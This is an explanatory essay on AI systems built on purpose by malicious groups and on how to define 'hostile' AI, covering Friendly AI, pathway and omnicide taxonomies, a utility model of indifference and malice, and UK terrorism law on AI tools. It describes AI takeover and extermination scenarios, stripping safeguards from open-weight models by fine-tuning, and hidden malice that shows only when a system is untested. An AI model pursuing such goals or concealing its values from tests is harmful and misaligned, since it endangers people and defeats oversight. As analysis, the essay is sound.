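# Hostile AI built on purpose by malicious groups, and what counts as hostile

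## AI models, Friendly AI and where the question comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people by accident, and most research on AI safety is about preventing such accidents. A smaller body of work is about people who would want to cause harm. Terrorist organisations, doomsday cults and other malicious groups might try to build an AI system that is hostile to most of humanity. Malicious groups here are organised groups outside any government that seek to seriously harm people other than their own members. A hostile system's choices would predictably damage people's basic interests, either because it aimed to or because it gave those interests no weight. Whether a group could build one depends a good deal on how people make AI systems and who can get the parts.

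### How a language model works

Most AI systems that people use in 2026 are built around a language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the underlying method, deep learning, as a way for software to learn from examples instead of from hand-written instructions. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength.

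Training finds good values for the weights. Developers feed the model a passage of text, and it predicts the next fragment. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, law or chemistry. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who copies the file that stores them has the whole model. Producing the file is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

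A newly trained model will continue a ransom note as fluently as a recipe. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than the first stage of training. A model's safeguards consist of these refusals, together with filters and monitoring. Further fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals.

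An agent is a model that software has connected to tools such as a web browser. The user supplies a goal, the model writes the next step, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model and software repeat these steps, perhaps hundreds of times, until the job is finished or something stops them. The safety survey counts agents as an added danger even when everyone means well, because a person has less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

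How easily a model can be misused also depends on who holds its weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests to it, so it can watch for abuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Researchers and small firms gain a lot from such models. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a developer cannot recall one after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

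### Friendly AI and the choice of goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), coined the term "Friendly AI". The institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", and gives "hostile" and "unFriendly" as the opposites. The capital F marks a technical use. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that the word describes an AI's outward behaviour and implies nothing about its internal workings, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human warmth.

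To the objection that all morality is relative, Yudkowsky answered that designers don't need a perfect definition. If 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out the human species would be bad, designers have at least one definite target. This seems a fair reply for designers who share that view, but it gives no protection against those who don't, such as members of an omnicidal group, one that wants all or nearly all humans dead.

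Friendly AI is defined as benefiting humanity, so a system that served its builders faithfully and ruined everyone else would be unFriendly. The newer vocabulary makes this easier to miss. According to the Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* entry, researchers replaced "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment" starting around 2015. Many people now use "aligned" for a system that does what its developers or users intend, and in that sense even a death cult's AI could be well aligned.

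Yudkowsky argues that making an AI friendly takes deliberate work because friendliness doesn't arise by default, and that hatred doesn't either. *What is Friendly AI?* warns against imagining a machine that resents its makers as an enslaved human would. It argues that resentment and ambition are complex products of millions of years of evolution and won't appear in source code unprompted. In the longer work, Yudkowsky likened AI to clay, which a maker can form into any shape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

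The thesis is about which minds are possible in principle. It does not address whether particular builders, with the tools they have, can give a machine the goal they want. Language models also complicate the palm-tree argument, because developers train them on human writing, which contains patterns of both spite and kindness. Even so, skill at chemistry or programming does not by itself determine what a system will use the skill for.

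### Three routes to harm

If an engineer puts an AI system in charge of a city's water treatment plant and it makes a catastrophic mistake, or pursues a target that its designers specified badly, the result is an accident, since nobody wanted it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an extreme example, in which designers train a system to make humans smile and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

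In the second case, an attacker asks an ordinary assistant to help break into the water company's computers. This is misuse because the harmful purpose belongs to the attacker. The model still helps other people with everyday tasks such as homework and tax forms.

A system made to be harmful is different because the harmful goal is part of the system itself. For example, a group might retrain or instruct a model to work towards damaging water supplies, then run it as an agent. The system keeps that goal even when its builders are asleep, have fallen out or are in prison.

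The line between misuse and deliberate construction is blurry. Someone who gives an off-the-shelf agent a harmful instruction and leaves it running for a week is doing some of both. It makes sense to count anyone who chooses what a system does as a builder, whether they train it, retrain it or only instruct it. The distinction is still useful because a company can fight misuse by refusing requests and closing accounts, but neither measure stops a system that is already running on someone else's hardware.

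Current surveys of AI risk tend to pass over the third route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are harms from widespread adoption, such as lost jobs. Its malicious-use chapter covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, and its summary of these mostly describes AI as a tool that people use. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) have gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications into a database that they keep up to date. They sort each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the AI is released for use.

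A machine that a cult had built to kill would be hard to classify under that scheme, because a human decided to build it but the system's own decisions would cause the deaths. Slattery and colleagues put risks with mixed or unclear causes in an "Other" category, which holds 21% of the risks they coded. They also note that the older classifications rarely covered how human decisions and machine behaviour combine.

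### Yampolskiy's table of pathways

An earlier scheme, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, included deliberate construction as a separate category. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies AI systems by how and when they become dangerous. It lists three external causes (deliberate action, human error and the system's environment) and one internal cause, changes the system makes to itself. It then divides each of the four by whether it occurs before or after deployment. The examples in the table are Yampolskiy's.

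| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A military builds robot soldiers; an insider sabotages the code or the training data | Designers leave bugs in, or give the system goals that disregard human safety | A complete program arrives from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system develops goals of its own while it grows |
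| **After deployment** | A hacker alters the system; a user lies to it or orders it to do harm | The system misreads a command, or a user gives a foolish one | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system more capable than humans discards its friendliness as a bias |

Some of these cells are there for completeness, and Yampolskiy admitted that the cosmic ray is very unlikely. His argument rests on the first column, where one example is a system built to cure cancer. Changing a single sign from plus to minus in the formula that scores its results may make the same system, with the same skills, work to maximise the number of cancer cases. The example fits a language model only loosely, because no single line of its code states its purpose. But Yampolskiy also expected off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design, which is close to what a user of an agent now gets.

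He also ranked the pathways in *Fighting malevolent AI*, his 2016 version for general readers in The Conversation. He considered the film plot in which machines wake up and rebel perhaps the least likely, and deliberate design the most dangerous, because a malicious designer can include every flaw that a careless one leaves in by accident, and add more. Critics of AI safety research often say that the feared behaviour depends on how engineers happen to build a system and may never appear. He replied that this objection fails when someone builds a system to be dangerous.

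Both points are valid, but they support less than Yampolskiy concluded from them. The possibility that a malicious design could contain every flaw shows how bad the worst case is, but not how many people want to build such a system or could do so. Yampolskiy gave no count of attempts.

Another weakness of the table, for anyone thinking about terrorism, is that its columns record how a system became dangerous but not whom it endangers. Yampolskiy imagined an AI that the Islamic State designs correctly to enforce its version of religious law. He recognized that one community may judge a system safe and another judge it dangerous, yet he oddly classified this AI under "by mistake", as a product that works as intended but fails to win universal acceptance.

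The other weakness comes from the division between before and after deployment, which works when one developer builds a system and then releases it. A group that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it is working after the original developer's release but before its own, so it belongs in both cells of the first column.

### The al-Qaeda question and the argument in four premises

The worry about extremists predates the table. In *Creating Friendly AI*, dated 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky argued against proposals to give up AI research altogether. He predicted that computing power would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of nations that ignored a ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Three months later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. By May 2004, Yudkowsky said people occasionally asked him, "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?" He replied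 that well-meaning researchers worried him more.

The 2001 forecast looks right about the direction and half wrong about the mechanism. Cheaper computing has not made it possible to train a leading model at home, but people can get a finished model as a file of weights that somebody else paid to train.

Spelled out as an argument, the worry behind the al-Qaeda question has four premises:

1. Some malicious groups want an AI system that is hostile to most people.
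2. At least one of these groups can get or make such a system.
3. The system would do serious harm whether or not it obeyed the group.
4. Nobody would stop it in time.

If all four premises are true, a group of this kind will sooner or later do serious harm with a hostile AI. The third premise covers both an obedient system that does the damage its builders intended and a disobedient one that does some other damage, which perhaps nobody chose. Yampolskiy gave a reason for the fourth. He thought little could be done about deliberate misdesign once AI was widespread, especially while making a malevolent AI was not a crime.

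A conclusion that needs four premises is less certain than any one of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001 about a future with many separate AIs, comparing it to flipping through enough cards to turn up the ace of spades. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Real attempts would not be independent, because both defenders and later plotters learn from a failed plot.

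The argument also needs "such a system" to mean the same thing in every premise. An open-weight model with a murderous instruction is easy to get but may achieve very little. A system that could threaten most people alive would easily satisfy the third premise, but it might be far beyond any cult's means. Someone who accepts premise two with the first system in mind, and premise three with the second, has not yet shown that any group could obtain a system that dangerous.

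## What makes an AI system hostile

People call AI systems "hostile" in at least four senses, and the argument about malicious groups has to use one of them consistently. The word can mean that a system aims to cause harm or that it disregards people's interests. Someone who cares more about casualties than motives may call a system hostile because of its effects, while a court will usually consider why someone built it.

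If a cult trains an agent to kill strangers and it does so, the agent is hostile by all four criteria: aim, disregard, effects and purpose. In harder cases the criteria give different results because they describe different things. Aim and disregard describe how the system chooses. Its effects also depend on how capable it is and what gets in its way. Purpose describes what the builders intended, and they may have changed their minds or died by the time the system acts.

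### Neutral machines and selfish ones

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), one of the few papers about making a dangerous AI on purpose, defines Unfriendly AI very broadly, as the opposite of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. The paper describes it as a hypothetical general-purpose AI that has a negative effect on humanity, can do great harm and has values at odds with human ones. Such an AI doesn't have to be antagonistic, since being "neutral to our needs" is enough.

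A system can be lethal without hating anyone. A powerful machine whose goal required all the farmland would starve people as surely as one whose goal was to kill them. But neutrality can't be what makes it hostile, because almost every machine is neutral. A chess program gives no weight to human needs and hurts nobody. The parts of the definition that matter are the capacity for harm and the negative effect. A neutral system harms people only when that is the best way to achieve its goal, so whether it is hostile depends on what the goal is and who obstructs it.

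After defining "unfriendly", Pistono and Yampolskiy switch to "malevolent" and apply it both to systems designed to injure people and to systems that went wrong through a programming mistake or a hardware failure. This blurs a difference that matters for preventing harm. Making the harmful route more difficult, for instance by guarding the farmland, may be enough to send an indifferent system elsewhere, but a malicious system would look for another way to hurt people.

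In *Godseed*, the AI researcher Eray Özkural (2014) asked whether anyone could design a reliably benevolent superhuman AI. He used a narrower notion, in which a malicious agent has to put itself first. He traced malice to selfishness, to thinking that "neglects the rest of the world". His examples include misinforming someone on purpose, taking resources that others need to survive, destroying life for gain, and being indifferent to another's suffering or death. The last example shows that he did not confine malice to hatred. Özkural did not consider a merely neutral agent "good", since it wouldn't help anyone, but he did not call it malicious on that ground alone.

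Selfishness is a poor test of hostility in AI built by malicious groups. An AI that lets itself be destroyed while carrying out a cult's orders can be hostile without being selfish. Özkural partly recognized this problem, but he added that malice remains self-regarding even when it seeks no selfish reward, which is hard to make sense of. He also recommended selfless goals as a remedy, but the one he ranked as most benevolent was preserving and spreading life and culture through the universe, and he conceded that an AI pursuing it might "decimate humans to heal the earth" if they threatened the biosphere. By the end of the essay, he accepted that the line between benevolent and malevolent rules was not clear-cut.

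Neither definition properly accounts for who is harmed, and neither does Yampolskiy's table of pathways. Pistono and Yampolskiy write of harm to humanity as a whole, so a system that enriched half the world by ruining the other half would be hard to classify. Özkural considers only the agent's attitude to itself. A useful description of a malicious group's AI names the people it is hostile to, since they will rarely include its builders.

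### Human intent and machine intent

When a group builds a machine to kill, the intent to kill could belong to the group, the machine or both. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies imagined catastrophes by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It covers only events in which all or almost all humans die. Its five categories are unintentional killing and killing intended by a state, by another institution, by individuals or by the AI itself. These cover every case, and a story that fits several categories goes in the first that matches.

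They wrote a scenario for each:

- **No intent.** Robots take over work and then politics, solar panels replace farmland because machines pay better than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.
- **States.** Governments write their red lines into drone fleets, which then escalate a border conflict faster than leaders can stop it.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after making a vaccine for its own staff.
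- **Individuals.** Groups of people who want humanity gone rehearse an attack with AI assistants in simulated worlds until the plan works.
- **The AI.** Systems that began by running companies acquire enough robots to do without people, and then harvest humans, along with the rest of the living world, for materials and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman borrow the rule of transferred intent from criminal law. If someone sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd as well, the law treats all the deaths as murder. Similarly, if attackers mean to kill one population and nearly everyone dies, the taxonomy classifies the omnicide as intentional. A group that wants an AI system hostile to only one people could therefore cause an intentional omnicide if the system turns out to be hostile to everyone.

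The first-match rule can hide a machine's intent, though. Suppose a group tells an agent to kill as many people as it can, the police arrest the whole group, and the agent carries on until almost nobody is left. Individuals intended to kill, so the case goes under individuals, and the classification doesn't record that a machine is still pursuing the goal. It seems better to ask about human intent and machine intent separately. In this case, both the group and the agent intend to kill. In the pathogen story, the people intend to kill and their robots are just equipment. In the harvesting story, the machines intend to kill and the people don't. In the starvation story, neither people nor machines set out to exterminate anyone.

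An AI can also intend to kill without malice. The machines in the harvesting story deliberately kill people for their carbon. If they could get carbon more easily from rock, they would have no reason to harm anyone. The taxonomy puts them in the same category as an AI that wants humans dead as an end in itself, even though nothing offered to that AI would remove its reason to kill.

### Putting numbers on indifference and malice

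A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Suppose a system ranks plans by adding up what each group gains, after multiplying each group's gain by a weight:

score of a plan = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is what group i gains in basic interests such as life, health and freedom, with losses as negative numbers, and wᵢ is the weight the system gives that group. These weights are not the weights inside a neural network. The system picks the plan with the highest score. If a group's weight is zero, the system is indifferent to it. If the weight is negative, the group's losses raise the score, and the system is malicious towards it. A system is partial to its builders if it gives them a higher weight than outsiders.

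Three plans affect two groups, the builders and the outsiders. Under Plan A, the builders gain 10 and the outsiders lose 2. Under Plan B, the builders gain 6 and the outsiders gain 4. Under Plan C, the builders gain nothing and the outsiders lose 10.

| Weights (builders, outsiders) | Plan A (10, −2) | Plan B (6, 4) | Plan C (0, −10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 10 | −10 | B |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0 | A |
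| (1, −1) | 12 | 2 | 10 | A |
| (1, −2) | 14 | −2 | 20 | C |

An impartial system picks B, an indifferent one picks A, and a strongly malicious one picks C, even though C doesn't benefit its builders. The system with weights (1, −1) counts every unit of the outsiders' loss as a gain, yet it picks A, as the indifferent system does.

A range of weights leads to plan A. If the builders' weight stays at 1 and the outsiders' weight is w, plan A scores 10 − 2w, plan B scores 6 + 4w and plan C scores −10w. A beats B when w is below 2/3 and beats C when w is above −1.25, so a system with any weight between those values chooses A. That range includes a system that cares about outsiders half as much as about its builders, one that doesn't care about them, and one that wants them hurt. Someone who saw only the choice of A could not tell which of these systems had made it.

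The malice stays hidden in this example because acting on it would take too much from the builders. Moving from A to C gives the builders 10 less and does the outsiders 8 more units of damage, so the system prefers C only if it values each unit of damage at more than 1.25. If plan C gave the builders 3 instead of nothing, a system with weights (1, −1) would score it 13 against A's 12 and switch to C, while the indifferent system would stay with A. So a system with a good record might turn vicious without any change in its values, because hurting people no longer required its builders to give up as much.

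A better test would offer two plans that are equally good for the builders but do different amounts of harm to outsiders, say (10, −2) and (10, −5), where the first number is the builders' payoff and the second is the outsiders'. A system that gives outsiders any positive weight would prefer the milder plan, one that gives them negative weight would prefer the harsher plan, and an indifferent system would have no preference. The test works only if the system doesn't realise it is being tested.

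The formula also covers groups that want their own members dead. With weights (−1, −1), the three plans score −8, −10 and 10, so the system picks C. This system is malicious towards everyone, including its builders, so it isn't partial.

The model is a simplification that measures very different losses in a common unit and ignores differences within each group. It needs an extra term for a system that pursues a goal unrelated to anyone's welfare, because if every weight is zero, all plans score the same. The weights describe a pattern in a system's choices, and no language model contains a list of them. A chatbot that is kind under one instruction and vicious under another may not have a stable pattern.

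### Four awkward cases

The criteria disagree most usefully about systems on the edge of the category.

| System | Its aim | Disregard | Effects | Builders' purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips | Of everyone | Ruinous if it is powerful | Making paperclips |
| Chatbot that praises massacres | Hard to say | Hard to say | Depend on who is reading | A joke, or recruitment |
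| Army's targeting system | Hitting enemy forces | Of bystanders, if badly designed | Enemy deaths, perhaps others | Winning a war |
| Weak agent told to destroy humanity | Human extinction | Worse than disregard | Close to none | Destruction, or a stunt |

The paperclip maximiser comes from a thought experiment in which a very capable AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Nobody wanted harm and harm isn't the system's goal, so it isn't hostile by the criteria of purpose or aim. It is hostile by the criteria of disregard and effects, which seem to give the right answer, since the lack of ill will wouldn't help the victims. Özkural objected that the story depends on a long chain of unlikely steps, and that a ridiculous goal is a poor example of intelligent design. That may well be true of sensible designers, but the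 objection is about how likely the story is. Someone who wanted a catastrophe could choose that goal deliberately, and the same code would then also meet the purpose criterion.

It is difficult to find any aim in a chatbot that praises massacres. Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism law, described off-the-shelf "terrorist" chatbots that their makers present as satire in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. He found that they would promote terrorism, but their replies depended overwhelmingly on the question, and a chatbot playing Osama bin Laden would also give out a recipe for lemon sponge. Effects are just as hard to establish because, as Hall pointed out, the internet is full of harmful content and little terrorism results from it. Most such chatbots are probably offensive but not hostile in the sense meant here. A satirist's chatbot and a recruiter's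 might produce identical text and differ only in their purpose.

An army's targeting system meets three of the criteria, since its aim, its effects and its purpose all involve killing enemy soldiers. Militaries come first on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of those who might create malevolent AI, so their use of "malevolent" covers a good deal of ordinary defence spending. Calling the system "hostile to enemy forces" is more accurate and leaves open whether the war is just. Whether it is also hostile to civilians near the target depends on how much weight it gives them. It need not be malicious even towards the enemy. If it stops firing once they surrender, it was killing them only as a means to an end. The two sides will disagree about whether to call it a threat or a protection, and whose standard should count is a separate problem.

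The agent told to destroy humanity is the opposite case, with the worst aim of any system in the table but no harmful effects. Someone gave roughly this instruction to a program named ChaosGPT in 2023. It seems best to call the program malicious but not hostile, because its choices don't predictably damage anybody and the label should separate a murderous goal from the ability to act on it. That classification could change, because a stronger model given the same instruction could be hostile.

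These cases favour the definition that combines aim or disregard with predictable damage to a group's basic interests. Because the damage must be predictable, luck doesn't affect whether a system counts as hostile. An agent that is capable of poisoning a reservoir but fails because a valve sticks is still hostile to the people who drink from it, while a well-behaved system that kills someone in a freak accident is not. The builders' purpose doesn't belong in the definition, because the same code does the same things regardless of who wrote it or why. But purpose may be the only criterion that works for deciding whom to punish.

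### The purpose criterion in British law

Hall called generative AI a "wicked child", able to do harm but not legally responsible for it. Harrison Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists* reported that Hall had earlier worried about chatbots programmed to spread violent extremism and, worse, chatbots that "decide" to. Courts can't try a chatbot for such a decision, so in his 2025 report Hall looked for a responsible human somewhere between the first developer and the last user.

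Hall concluded that existing law was adequate for AI that helps with attacks. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism, so a person who built a model to help others plan attacks would probably commit an offence before anybody used it. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers possession of information that is by its nature useful to terrorists, and Hall thought that a model specially adapted to give attack-planning advice would count. Making a malevolent AI is very likely a crime in Britain if the maker has terrorist intent, although Yampolskiy once complained that it was not a crime. Hall's analysis left out agents and autonomous weapons, though.

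He found a gap in the law on propaganda. It is an offence to publish a statement that encourages terrorism, but someone who talks alone with a chatbot publishes nothing to another person, and encouraging a machine is not a crime. So a developer who designed a chatbot to radicalise lonely people, one at a time, would not be helping anyone to break the law. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that the developer intended any particular illegal statement, because nobody can predict exactly what a chatbot will write.

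Hall proposed an offence aimed at the tool itself. Britain already has one for hacking tools, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person who makes, adapts or supplies a program intending that someone use it for computer crime is guilty even if nobody ever does. Hall thought that copying this wording directly for "terrorist chatbots" would catch too many people. It might cover a satirist experimenting with a chatbot. It might also cover the developer of any popular general-purpose model, who, like the maker of a word processor, can be virtually certain that some user among millions will produce terrorist content with it, and the law can treat virtual certainty as intent.

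He therefore preferred to ask what the program was specially designed to do. But only a small part of what terrorists publish meets the legal definition of encouraging terrorism, so it would be immensely difficult to prove that a developer had designed a program for exactly that part. He finally proposed an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He argued that this would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling people as terrorists when they don't need the special supervision that comes with the label.

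The proposal is careful, but it might not catch many people. Hall expected propagandists to rely mainly on standard tools not designed for hatred, and he knew of no chatbot built for terrorist radicalisation. Developers may also live abroad. Hall saw some value in the signal to technology companies and in having a law ready before anyone needed it.

In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025), as Home Secretary, agreed to include the recommendation in work on wider AI legislation but made no firm commitment to adopt it. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, observed in *Round 2* (2026), a note dated 3 March, that the online safety powers then before Parliament would not ban AI tools designed to create illegal content. Only a separate clause banned such tools, and it covered just those that generate child sexual abuse images.

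Two weeks later the House of Lords approved amendments that used a different criterion, the system's output rather than its makers' intent. According to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), they would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, including content that promotes terrorism, although they would also have required companies to assess and reduce the risks before release. The government preferred regulation to criminal law. The amendments are not among the measures listed in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), which summarises what became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026. Ministers instead gained a power to extend online safety duties to chatbot providers.

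The Act does adopt the purpose criterion for tools that generate child abuse images and tools that generate fake intimate images. The abuse-image offence, in the part of the Act headed *Sexual offences and offenders*, applies to a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. The official text still marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. A good purpose can also excuse possession, as the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organisations possess abuse-image generators for testing.

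Osborne Clarke lists no equivalent offence for programs that stir up hatred, so Hall's proposal remains a recommendation that ministers have agreed to consider. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) complained that "slow law lags behind fast tech" and planned to devote a last annual report to the digital side of terrorism. His term as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation ended in November 2026, and the *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website* page names Rupert Jones as his successor.

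## Systems that are friendly to their builders and hostile to others

Suppose a village at the head of a river puts an AI system in charge of its sluice gates and tells it to keep the village's fields green. In a dry year the system shuts the gates, so the village eats well and the farms downstream fail. The system's choices predictably protect the villagers' basic interests and ruin the farmers', so it is friendly to the villagers and hostile to the farmers. It can be both because friendliness and hostility each describe a relation between the system and a particular group of people.

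The disagreement starts when people call a system "friendly" or "hostile" without saying to whom. The villagers and the farmers would choose opposite words for the same machine, and a terrorist organisation could sincerely call its own AI friendly. Either somebody's judgement has to decide which word applies, or speakers have to keep saying which group they mean.

### Harm done "halfway on purpose"

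Yudkowsky once wrote that few people would prefer to destroy the world, so anyone who did destroy it would probably do so by mistake. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a LessWrong post from May 2012 or earlier, accepts this but adds that an AI can do terrible harm without destroying the world, and that its builders might benefit greatly.

The post supposes that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable AI may gain power that nobody else can challenge. People care more about themselves, their relatives and their allies than about strangers. Much of their good behaviour also depends on the likelihood of punishment, so it may disappear when they are sure they won't be punished. They are good at deceiving themselves about their motives, too. The builders would therefore harm everyone else for selfish reasons while believing that they were helping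 humanity, which is what the post means by "halfway on purpose". Sincere promises would be worth little, because the builders would have made them before they had the power.

The evidence for this is mixed. The post cites wartime atrocities, the Stanford prison experiment and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. These cases are mostly about people under orders or group pressure, and the leaders of an AI project might have nobody above them. One commenter noted that many of Milgram's volunteers refused, and that countries like the United States have few corrupt politicians. The post's author replied that politicians have incentives to behave better. That seems a good answer, since the worry is about what people do once those incentives are gone.

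The author expected the danger to come from a rich organisation such as IBM, Google or the US Department of Defense, not from extremists. But the point about self-deception applies to extremists too. Hitler, the post's main example, believed he was saving the world. If people can build a system hostile to outsiders without thinking of themselves as evil, asking builders about their intentions is a poor way to find the dangerous ones. It makes more sense to identify a malicious group by the harm it seeks, whatever it thinks of its own motives.

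In the comments, one reader objected that a small group whose AI benefited only the group would have succeeded in building a Friendly AI. The reader distinguished making an AI that is good for anybody at all from choosing whom it should be good for. On this view, the post was about why someone might build a Friendly AI that is unfriendly to most humans. Another reader answered that "abandoning the 99%" might not count as benefiting humans. The author agreed, citing the words "on the whole" in the Singularity Institute's definition.

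A method for making an AI reliably serve people does not determine which people it serves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a researcher at DeepMind, gave the name "simple thesis" to the idea that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they liked afterwards. He doubted that the two problems were so separate, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, and it may be much harder to make such a system respect rights. If he is right, this bias does not favour outsiders, since "take as much land as possible" is easier to turn into a score than "never violate anyone's rights".

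### Serving the operator and serving everyone

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the two sides of this dispute direct alignment and social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of what it does to other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

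One of their examples is a man called Mark, who designs a system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The system also increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed by this, so the system fails at direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and doesn't change course, so the system is doing what he wants and fails only at social alignment. The software and the damage are the same in both versions. Similarly, a militia's AI that kills bystanders would be misaligned with a commander who regretted the deaths and well aligned with one who didn't care.

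Researchers often don't say which kind of alignment they mean. The researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Korinek and Balwit quoted this definition and observed that the operator might want something very harmful to others. Other definitions refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers commonly assume that an AI with one principal, the person it acts for, should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI with several principals should satisfy their combined preferences. Neither approach gives weight to outsiders' interests unless a principal cares about them.

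Gabriel listed six things that a designer could align an AI with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. The first four offer outsiders no protection from a malicious user, since people can intend harm and want others to suffer. More information doesn't necessarily help. Gabriel noted David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, so a terrorist who knew every relevant fact could still want a massacre. Research that helps an AI identify what its user intends could therefore also make it more useful to that terrorist.

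An AI that respected everyone's interests would be safer, but Gabriel thought it would still need principles for settling conflicts. Punishing an innocent scapegoat could serve a society's collective interest if it prevented a riot, but it would still be wrong. He concluded that designers should align AI with principles that combine human direction with limits on what the system may do to anyone.

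Korinek and Balwit also noted that social alignment depends on the size of the group. A company's AI can be aligned with its staff and shareholders but misaligned with the country, and a country's AI can be misaligned with the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a cult's AI could be socially aligned within the cult. They expected small, homogeneous groups to agree on more than large ones do, so a sect whose members agree about everything has a more complete set of wishes to give a machine than humanity does.

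### The builders' standard

Some people would let the builders decide whether a system is friendly. Their argument goes like this:

1. A machine is good if it does what it is for.
2. The people who build it decide what it is for.
3. So a system that does what its builders want, without injuring them, is friendly.

The argument describes how engineers test most products, and it gives them something to check. But its premises show only that the system works. A poison that kills quickly works well, but it is not good for the person who drinks it. Builders can decide what a machine is for, but this gives them no authority over other people's lives. The conclusion is reasonable if "friendly" means "friendly to the builders", but it does not follow if the word means anything wider.

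Builders may not even judge their own case well. If the halfway argument is correct, their judgment will be least reliable when they have the most power and the most to gain from misjudging themselves.

### The standard of the people it affects

Alternatively, a system could count as hostile to a group if the group's members, knowing how it treats them, would call it hostile. Hostility involves damage to basic interests, and the people who suffer that damage usually know about it first. They also have less reason than the builders to explain it away. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same issue about ordinary products when it asks whether developers should consider only the user's goals and well-being or other people's as well.

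But people object to many things that do them no serious harm. Gabriel gave the example of preferences about other people's sexuality or private behaviour. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality might see it as an attack when an AI treats gay couples like any others. Aggressors can also suffer real losses, as a kidnapper does when a police AI finds the hostage. If anyone who dislikes a system can declare it hostile, each side in a conflict will use the word only for the other side's machines.

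Good intentions wouldn't stop others from seeing such a system as hostile. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson told him that many people would see even a well-meant attempt to build a world-ruling AI as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that a person who voluntarily divides a pie into fair shares isn't on the same moral level as one who seizes all of it. He was right about the morality, but Hanson was predicting how people would react, and they may still resent a stranger who divides the pie without asking them.

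The objection that "hostile" is only a label is much weaker when the speaker says whom the system is hostile to. Whether a village's sluice gates will predictably starve the farmers downstream is a question of fact, and the villagers can admit the answer without changing sides. An army can truthfully call its own missiles hostile to enemy pilots, which it couldn't do if the word only meant the other side's weapons. Once the two sides agree on whom a system harms, they can argue about whether the harm is justified.

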